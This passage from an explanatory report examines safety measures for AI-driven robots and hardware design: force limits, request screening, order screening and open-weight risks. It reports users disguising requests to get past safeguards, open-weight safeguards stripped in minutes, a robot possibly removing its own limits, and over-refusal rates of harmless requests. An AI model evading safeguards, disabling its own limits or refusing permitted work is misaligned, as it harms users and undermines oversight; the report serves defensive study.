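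Fixing the failures may also make robots less useful. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) warns that training a model to avoid harm may impede desirable skills. For example, a care robot has to push and lift people, so a model that treats all force on people as dangerous could not help someone out of bed. Alt and colleagues cite the IS-Bench benchmark, in which instructing models to reason about safety made them safer but considerably worse at their tasks.

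### Limits built into the machine

A machine can enforce some limits whether or not the model understands the danger. A motor can be limited to a safe force, and Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard allows a driver to reject high speeds. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that a model's refusals are too weak to serve as the safety boundary, citing the 22 safety refusals in RoboHarm's 300 trials.

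Force limits don't cover most of what went wrong in these studies, however. Alt and colleagues point out that existing safety standards deal mainly with collisions, and a robot can hand a toddler a knife slowly and gently. A safe force also depends on what the robot is holding, because pressure is force divided by area. A push of 10 N through a flat pad of 1 cm² produces

10 N / 0.0001 m² = 0.1 MPa

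but the same push through a blade that touches 0.1 mm² produces 100 MPa, a thousand times as much. The robot would have to identify the knife before it could apply the right limit, which again depends on its perception. A simpler rule, such as keeping knives in a drawer the robot cannot open, would be more reliable.

Fixed limits also do little against deliberate misuse, since a person who builds a weapon can leave them out. A robot with access to its own hardware might remove them too, though current robots have trouble with much simpler repairs. Alt and colleagues note that stopping a faulty fleet may require visits to many warehouses and homes, while a permanent network connection for remote shutdown gives attackers a way in.

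### Screening requests and orders

Developers can refuse or report requests for dangerous designs. In the Yemen case, safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, and the group had to disguise the rest. This is evidence that safeguards create obstacles, but equally that persistent users can get around them, because a request to tune a controller may look the same for a weapon as for a delivery drone. Even new models have gaps. Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on long conversations about weapons when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer normally adds.

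Screening also stops people with good reasons to ask. Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82 per cent of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, down from 3.05 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Suppose one hardware request in 100,000 is for a weapon, and a screening program catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly stops 0.82 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch nine of the ten for weapons and stop about 8,200 harmless ones, so only about one in 900 stopped requests would be dangerous. Looking at an account's whole history would reduce false alarms and make it harder to hide a project by splitting it into separate requests, but it would give users less privacy.

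A developer can't screen requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can alter them to remove its safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism found that removing safeguards this way lowered one small 2024 Meta model's safety score from 97 to about 3 out of 100, and that the process can take only minutes. That model is probably poor at engineering, so the risk depends on how well the best freely available models can design hardware.

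Manufacturers could also screen orders for parts of dangerous machines. Many companies that make DNA to order already compare requests with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, and contract manufacturers already inspect design files for parts they can't make. But nobody appears to have published a test of this kind of screening for machines. DNA is easier to screen because its sequence largely determines what it does, whereas a camera bracket may fit a weapon equally well. A buyer can also divide an order among several suppliers, print the brackets at home or start with a shop-bought drone. Checks would work better on the few specialised components that weapons need and ordinary machines rarely use, some of which governments already restrict through export controls.
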